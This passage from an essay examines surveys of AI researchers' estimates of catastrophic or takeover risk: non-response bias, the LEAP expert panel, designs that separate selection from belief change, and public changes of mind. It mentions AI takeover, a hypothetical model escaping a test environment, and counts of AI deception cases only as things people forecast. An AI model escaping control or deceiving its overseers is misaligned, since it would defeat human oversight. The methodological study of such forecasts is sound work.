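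The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a larger drop than chance would easily produce in samples of this size. The median stayed steady because so many people answer exactly 5%.

Over the same period, the forecast date for a 50% chance of AI that outperforms humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share of researchers who thought disaster was reasonably likely fell. The 2023 survey added four publication venues to the original two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. Each survey questioned a fresh sample, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in that share came from researchers changing their minds and how much from turnover in a fast-growing profession.

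AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but it has only described the results as coming soon.

A separate team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024. The team didn't ask for a p(doom), but did ask the open question "What worries you most about AI?" It described the answers in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and concluded that the survey suggested researchers were not concerned about that threat. This can be consistent with a 5% median p(doom), because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of misinformation at 95% would probably name misinformation as the bigger worry.

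Researchers may have become more cautious since 2024. In a survey that year, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Anyone who favours a slowdown should also oppose developing AI as quickly as possible, so if views had not changed, we would expect the 2024 share to be the larger one, but it was smaller. However, the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, and a person can favour a slowdown because of unemployment or misuse without raising their p(doom).

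### Catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The most recent forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were:

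| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is mainly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

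The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI. With slow progress, the share was about 30%.

These conditional answers show how a group's p(doom) could rise without selection and without any change in how dangerous its members think powerful AI would be. Suppose an expert's answers match the medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid. If the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If a year of impressive new models raises that chance to 60%, the estimate rises to 6.8%.

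Among the safety leaders, too, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in their estimates.

Even if certain of rapid progress, the median expert would give 10%, well below the leaders' 25%. But the two questions cover different events. Only the leaders' survey would count an AI that took permanent control without killing anybody, and only the panel's would count a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest in charge.

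### People who don't answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, shows how much it could matter. They asked four groups how likely human-level AI was to turn out extremely badly for humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe:

| Group | People invited | Response rate | Mean estimate |
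|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The more worried groups had higher response rates. Worry may not be the reason, because the two most responsive groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to run and so knew who was asking. The uneven response rates still raised the mean across all respondents, which was 18%. It would be about 12% if each group were weighted by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied.

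Some people stayed away because of their opinions, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, who told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then sent personal emails pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to take part, and three did. These three people's forecasts did not suggest that people who expected human-level AI to come late had avoided the survey, but the comparison covered only dates, not risk. Three people are also too few to represent the 25 who still did not take part.

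Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected similar objections to the 2023 Expert Survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because many seemed to him to be written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She also pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

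If people like Dietterich refuse to take part because they find the extinction questions misguided, the survey overstates the profession's worry. Van Erven's answers are in the data, so his regret doesn't bias the result, but it suggests that some respondents attach little meaning to their numbers. Mitchell's full inbox is probably unrelated to her p(doom), but it suggests that the survey reaches too many junior researchers. Inviting more ethics researchers would probably have lowered the median, although nobody has checked.

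Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. She argued that a 15% response rate is normal for such a long mailing list, and compared it with 4% for the University College London survey. Her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who started it, 95% finished.

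The remaining group is people who, like Dietterich, opened the survey, looked at the questions and left. AI Impacts estimates that they were about 15% of those who looked, which would be roughly 490 researchers. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, including them would lower the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more from about 40% to 34%.

Grace's best evidence against the suspicion that committed activists produced the 5% median comes from respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of very advanced AI. Their median was also 5%, and worry about AI can hardly be why they spent fifteen minutes on the survey. This is good evidence, but it also means that the number largely reflects first impressions. Dietterich similarly complained that most respondents had not analyzed the risk carefully.

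A participant in a discussion of the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated how much bias it would take to change the picture. Let s be the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, and let r be how many times as likely such people are to respond as everyone else. The true share is then

s/(s + r(1 − s))

With s at 40%, the results are:

| How likely worried researchers are to respond, compared with others | True share at 10% or more |
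|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

A threefold bias would roughly halve the share. The participant thought a bias that large was implausible, because the invitation didn't mention risk and response rates differed between groups, such as academics and industry staff, by a factor of at most about 1.5. A true share between 30% and 50% seemed more likely to the participant. I find this a persuasive guess, but it isn't a measurement. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them is worried, to 91%, if all of them are.

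The critic who had started that discussion was unconvinced. Leading medical journals want response rates of at least 60%, and a computer science professor had told the critic that the results didn't match colleagues' opinions. The critic suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them $100 instead of $50. A survey organiser replied that they had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. This casts doubt on a Heckman correction based on payments, which works only if larger payments bring in more replies.

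### Have safety researchers become more worried?

None of these surveys gives good evidence that estimates within the safety field have risen, fallen or spread out since 2022. The median rises from 10% to 25% between the 2020 and 2026 surveys, but it falls from 30% to 25% if the comparison starts from the second question in 2021. The 2020 and 2021 surveys were about a year apart and had similar respondents, yet their medians differ by 10 or 20 points. Differences in wording and sampling can therefore have as large an effect as any trend in the table.

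The February 2026 mean of 34% has a margin of error of about six points in either direction, because it comes from 59 answers that varied widely. That range includes both of the 2021 means. Non-response adds more uncertainty. In 2021, half of the 44 people who answered put the first risk at 20% or higher, but another 73 didn't reply, so the share among everyone invited could have been anything from 19% to 81%.

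The evidence on the spread of answers is also weak. Individual answers ran from 2% to 96% in 2021 and from 5% to 95% in 2026, but a range depends only on the lowest and highest answers. The arrival of academics and engineers could have made views in the field much more varied without affecting a survey of summit attendees. The published results from 2026 group respondents by when they expect AGI but not by employer or training, so they can't show whether the newcomers differ from people who were in the field before 2022.

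The February survey also came before a run of public warnings in September 2026. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

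Christiano's warning sounds like a real increase in concern, at least about the next few years. Nanda's figure is less clearly a sign of one. An answer of 10% would have been in the lowest quarter of the February survey, although Nanda gave it as a minimum and was talking only about extinction. A number that makes headlines when a lab researcher states it publicly may be ordinary or even low among safety researchers.

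## Research designs that separate selection from changed minds

Surveys of AI safety researchers have been repeated cross-sections, meaning that each one sampled different people. A change in the median could therefore come from turnover, changes of mind or both. A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so it measures how much each person's views have changed.

Suppose that two yearly surveys of a field both find that 40 of its 100 members put the risk above 20%. The same 40 people may have stayed worried, or 13 worried members may have become calm while 13 calm ones became worried, or all 40 worried members may have resigned and been replaced by 40 equally worried hires. The survey totals are the same in all three cases, and only individual histories can distinguish the cases. Estimating the terms of the Price equation for a real field would also require those histories.

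### Forty-nine researchers asked twice

The two methods have produced different results in surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, machine learning researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) surveyed a new sample and also went back to the original respondents. The date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of such machines barely moved between the two samples, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people whose answers could be matched across both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076.

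At face value, individuals' forecasts slipped by 14 years, and the fresh sample didn't show the change because it included newcomers who expected faster progress. But 49 people are too few to rule out chance. Those 49 also answered the 2016 version of the question both times, while the fresh sample answered an easier version, about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so the new wording could also have hidden a slip in the fresh sample.

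The panel also lost most of its members. Of the 352 people who answered in 2016, 84 replied and 49 gave usable matched answers. Researchers with a first degree from Asia made up 29% of those who did not reply and 14% of those who did, and in the fresh sample this group expected human-level AI much sooner than researchers who had studied in North America. The missing people may therefore have started with earlier forecasts. That cannot explain why the other 49 shifted to later dates, but the missing people might have changed their forecasts differently.

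A single survey can mislead researchers about how knowledge relates to worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of people who attended a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, attendees' familiarity with the arguments had no clear correlation with their estimates of the risk. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.25, with more familiar attendees giving lower estimates. A researcher who had surveyed the audience only afterwards might have concluded that learning about AI risk makes people less worried. Comparing each person's answers from before and after the talk shows that the correlation appeared because newcomers had become more worried.

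### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the first continuous panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Members answer five or six questions about once a month. The panel later gave catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

The Institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It looked for computer scientists with highly cited or highly rated papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. It also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and panel members could recommend others. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The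 Institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations, which gives people who aren't especially worried about AI a reason to keep answering.

About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the Institute's candidate lists had completed a survey, and some groups were more likely to respond than others. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the results hardly changed. But those results were about AI's progress and uses, and the same reweighting could matter more for p(doom).

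In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They divided their probability among the levels of a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Averaging the levels, weighted by the probabilities a person gives them, produces that person's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the means for people who answered both times:

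| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of +0.20 would result if one expert in five moved up a whole level and the rest stayed put. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison, 74% actually ended within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. That is about 40 large rises and 29 large falls, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence for a general rise therefore comes mostly from the averages. Some of the large changes may also be noise, since people rarely divide up their probabilities in exactly the same way nine months apart.

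The comparison follows the same people, so turnover can't explain the rise, but it could still have several causes. Superforecasters started lower and moved further, which halved their distance from the experts. That is consistent with learning from AI's progress, because fast progress should surprise people more if they expected it to be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey of the panel in November and December 2025, reports that AI models had beaten most panellists' near-term expectations on benchmarks. But the Institute also publishes the panel's forecasts, so the superforecasters could have read the experts' forecasts and moved towards them.

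The question was about AI's impact rather than doom, so someone who moves from level 8 to level 9 may expect AI to cure most diseases or to wipe out humanity. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of the experts predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. The questions about catastrophe came a few weeks later. If the Forecasting Research Institute repeats them in 2027, it will have matched results on something much closer to p(doom).

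Even those results would provide little evidence about who enters AI safety, because LEAP's experts were already established when they joined the panel. A panel can detect selection into a career only if it starts following people before they choose one.

### Years in the field, year of the survey and year of entry

A researcher's estimate might depend on how long they have worked in the field, the year they answer and the year they joined. Sociologists call these age, period and cohort effects. Any two of these variables determine the third, so nobody can hold two constant and vary the third to see the third's effect. For example, someone who joined in 2020 and answers in 2026 has been in the field for six years.

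Suppose surveys of AI safety researchers found these mean p(doom)s (the figures are invented):

| Joined in | Asked in 2022 | Asked in 2024 | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| 2022 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 2024 | | 10% | 14% |

One explanation is that people join with an estimate of 10% and each year among worried colleagues adds two points. Another is that bad news about AI adds two points to everyone's estimate each year, and time in the field has no effect. Under this second explanation, higher salaries also attract recruits who are less and less worried compared with the people already there. This offsets the effect of the news on new recruits, so they always start at 10%. Both explanations fit every number in the table.

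The problem is algebraic. Write the mean estimate as

constant + αA + βP + γC

where A is years in the field, P is the calendar year, C is the year of entry, and A = P − C. Adding any number k to α and γ and subtracting it from β changes the prediction by k(A − P + C), which is always zero. A bigger sample would not help, and neither would following the same people for longer.

The same ambiguity affects Samuel Marks's impression that senior staff at Anthropic are more concerned than junior ones, because senior staff have usually both worked there longer and joined earlier.

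Machine learning researchers who never work on safety can serve as a comparison group, because they live through the same calendar years. If their estimates also rise by two points a year, news is the likelier cause. If their estimates stay flat, the cause is more likely to be something about working in the field. This assumes that both groups see roughly the same news and react to it similarly, which may be false for staff who work with unreleased models. Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady ones. If estimates jump in every cohort during the month a model escapes from a test environment, seniority is very unlikely to be the reason, since everyone gained only one month of it.

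### Following people from before entry until after exit

Researchers could start with machine learning students and people beginning introductory AI courses, some of whom will later work on safety. They could then add everyone who applies to a large fellowship such as MATS, which rejects most applicants. An independent team would ask each person for their p(doom) before the application deadline and promise never to share it with programmes or employers.

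Every six months, participants would estimate the chance of the same event happening by the same date. They would also report the estimate they would give in public, their guess at their colleagues' median estimate, and how likely they think rapid AI progress is. The researchers would record each person's pay, shareholdings and actual colleagues' estimates. They would also run short surveys just before and after any change of pay, team or employer, and keep surveying people for at least two years after they left the field.

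The team would need a lot of participants because few people leave. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 people from nine fellowships and tentatively estimated that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. A panel of 600 alumni might contain about 120 leavers. If individual changes in belief after leaving have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points (a guess), 120 leavers would be enough to reliably detect an average change of about 3 points. If only half of them reply, the average change would have to be more than 4 points to be detected as reliably.

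Existing data fall well short of what these designs require. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found none that published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. A 2025 alumni survey by MATS received 123 replies, heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Alumni who had decided that AI was safe and left the field would have been unlikely to answer.

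The table shows what each explanation predicts if it operates alone. Learning means responding to better evidence. The predictions for incentives assume an employer that benefits when its staff think the danger is high, such as a charity that raises money to prevent extinction.

| Stage | Selection | Incentives | Peer influence | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | Future entrants are already more worried than similar people who stay out | Estimates rise when a job comes within reach | Estimates rise among people with worried friends, whether or not they enter | Estimates rise among people who study the evidence, whether or not they enter |
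| During employment | Individuals change no more than outsiders do, but the average rises as less worried people leave | Estimates rise soon after joining and stay high while the rewards last | Estimates move towards the team's average, up or down | Estimates follow new evidence, up or down |
| Change in pay | Earlier estimates predict who accepts the new terms and who leaves | Estimates follow the money | No change | No change |
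| Change of employer | Earlier estimates predict who goes where | Estimates shift to suit the new employer | Estimates drift towards the new colleagues' average | No change, unless the new job gives access to new evidence |
| After leaving | No change | Estimates fall once income no longer depends on them | Estimates drift towards those of new colleagues | No change, until new evidence appears |

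Incentives at a frontier lab may point the other way. Staff who own shares have a financial reason to think the lab's products are safe, although a lab also attracts attention and talent by saying that its technology is powerful. Researchers would have to write down in advance which way they expect each employer's incentives to shift beliefs, because otherwise they could attribute any change to incentives.

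### Telling similar predictions apart

Suppose a recruit puts the risk at 10%, joins a team whose average estimate is 50%, and a year later puts it at 30%. Peer influence predicts this rise, but so do incentives and learning. If the recruit then leaves for an ordinary software company and the estimate falls to 15%, selection and learning both look doubtful, since neither predicts a change. Incentives and peer influence both predict a fall, because the recruit lost the old salary and the old colleagues at once.

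To separate peer influence from the financial incentive to please an employer, researchers need cases where one changes without the other. Share awards are useful because companies set the vesting dates in advance. Once a large award vests, an employee can leave without losing it and has less reason to please the employer, but still works beside the same people. An employee who moves to another team on the same pay has new colleagues but the same financial incentive. If employees' risk estimates change after transfers but not around vesting dates, peer influence is the better explanation, as long as the new team doesn't also work with different evidence.

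Comparing public and private estimates can reveal whether people misstate their beliefs in public. Even an anonymous survey may not reassure somebody at a small organization, so researchers could add a coin toss. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether their p(doom) is above 20%, so a "yes" doesn't reveal any individual's view. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and 15 from the half who answered truthfully, which means about 30% of the group are above 20%. If 45% of the same group publicly claim to be above 20%, some of them are overstating their worry. The method can't detect people who have persuaded themselves of the higher number, since they would also give it in private.

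Rejected applicants show how beliefs would have changed without the position. Suppose accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to a fellowship both put the risk at 25% on average when they apply, and a year later the accepted group averages 35% and the rejected group 30%. Someone who followed only the fellows would attribute a ten-point rise to the fellowship. The comparison suggests that five of those points came from something both groups experienced, such as a year of news, and that the other five came from the fellowship. Learning, colleagues and career incentives could all have contributed to the fellowship's effect.

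Many rejected applicants get into AI safety by another route, so this comparison would understate the effect of being in the field. Accepted applicants may also differ in other ways from rejected ones who started with the same p(doom). A fellowship could solve the second problem by choosing at random among applicants it considers equally good.

If learning explains the differences in belief, people with better evidence should also forecast near-term events better. Overall accuracy is unlikely to be a useful test of this, since the more accurate forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were no more or less worried about long-term risk than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

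The direction of people's errors might be more informative. Researchers could ask safety staff and outsiders how many serious cases of AI deception a named evaluator will report next year. If staff keep predicting twice as many as the evaluator reports, they are probably more worried than their evidence justifies. If outsiders keep predicting half as many, the staff know something that outsiders don't. But a person with a financial reason to exaggerate might exaggerate only about extinction, where nobody can check the answer, and forecast next year's incidents honestly to win an accuracy prize.

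### Hired beliefs, missing panellists and changed questions

Some applicants adopt a belief because they expect an employer to want it. If researchers first question them during the application, this incentive effect will look like selection, because the new recruits will seem to have been worried all along. An earlier answer, from an introductory course or a university class, would help separate the two. If someone's estimate of the risk was 5% as a student, 25% when applying and 8% six months after a rejection, they may have raised it because they were applying. The rejection could also have lowered it in other ways, such as by giving a disappointed applicant a reason to decide that the work didn't matter.

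Panellists can also stop answering. LEAP's expert completions fell by 23% between its first and second surveys and by 4% between the second and third. Worried people may quit because the subject distresses them or because they are too busy trying to prevent a disaster, and people who have stopped worrying may quit because the questions bore them. A matched comparison can still be accurate after losing people who were unusually worried at the start, as long as their estimates would have changed in the same way as everyone else's. It is less reliable when people leave because their estimates changed.

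Suppose 100 panellists start with a p(doom) of 20%. Over a year, half of them rise to 25% and half fall to 15%, so the average doesn't change. If 40 of the first group answer the next survey but only 25 of the second, because some have lost interest in AI risk, comparing the same people's answers across both surveys will show an average rise of 1.2 percentage points. Researchers could estimate this error by paying a random sample of the missing people well to answer a single question about their current p(doom).

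Repeated questioning can change people too. LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and someone who does that every month for three years may come to think about AI differently from colleagues who never joined. Adding a few new members each year would let researchers compare the newcomers' answers with the veterans'.

Small changes in wording can mislead as much as missing respondents. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal examined the 23% figure that LEAP's first report had presented as the experts' average probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, and the two questions can have different answers. An expert might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid",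 and a 77% chance of slower progress, in which case 20% still would. That expert should expect an average of about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid".

One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report but defended the format, arguing that it can check a forecast about the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. titotal suggested asking for the plain probability as well.

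Changing a panel's question, even to make it clearer, makes new answers harder to compare with old ones. If LEAP asked for the plain probability next time and the average came out at 30%, nobody could tell how much of the seven-point rise came from the new wording. The usual solution is to randomly assign half the panel to the old question and half to the new one in the same month, then use the difference between the halves to estimate the effect of the wording. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting their matched comparison to people who had answered the same form of the question both times. This restriction mattered because researchers in their fresh sample gave much earlier dates when asked to name a year for a given probability than when asked to name a probability for a given year.

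### Public changes of mind

Without a panel, people who want to know whether informed observers are becoming more worried often point to individuals who have publicly said their own worry has grown. Several well-known people said this in 2026.

Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, without a deadline. In November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This may be a large increase, but the statement doesn't include a number. If "high" means 15%, Christiano could still put the total at 22% and expect most of the danger to come sooner, but if it means 40%, the total must have nearly doubled.

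The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in the same month, in an essay called "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. This change in timing would raise Patel's p(doom) for 2030 if other beliefs stayed the same, but it need not change Patel's view of how likely things are to go badly once such AI exists.

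Fernando Borretti, a blogger who writes software, gave much fuller reasons in *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) for going from generally optimistic and excited about AI to extremely concerned. Early language models seemed very human and could explain morality well, so Borretti had hoped that alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem. But since about 2024, developers had relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Borretti thought this was making models more capable but harder to understand and more often misaligned. Borretti had also assumed that people would want to stay in control of AI, but then saw them let it write their articles and code, and treat ChatGPT as an oracle, which suggested that they might hand over control willingly. The essay gives no probability from before or after the change.

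Borretti's essay mostly describes learning, but Borretti also hints at a motive for the earlier optimism. Borretti grew up on science fiction in what felt like an age of technological stagnation, and AI was the first thing that made the imagined future seem close. People can have reasons to want a low p(doom) as well as a high one.

Accounts like these can't replace a panel because nobody knows how many people they represent. As an illustration, if the views of 1,000 observers changed in LEAP's proportions, 150 would become much more worried and 110 much less. If one in ten of the first group wrote about it, one in fifty of the second, and none of the hundreds whose views hardly changed, readers would find 15 essays by people who became more worried and about two by people who became less worried. The published ratio would be about seven to one, while the actual ratio would be less than three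 to two.

The accounts are not independent either. Christiano and Borretti both worry about what happens when training rewards models for succeeding, and Patel was reacting to mathematics results that were widely known in the field. The accounts also rely on memory or scattered statements to establish what each person used to believe. People who change their minds don't always remember accurately how sure they were, as some of the believers in Missoula showed after their prophecy failed.
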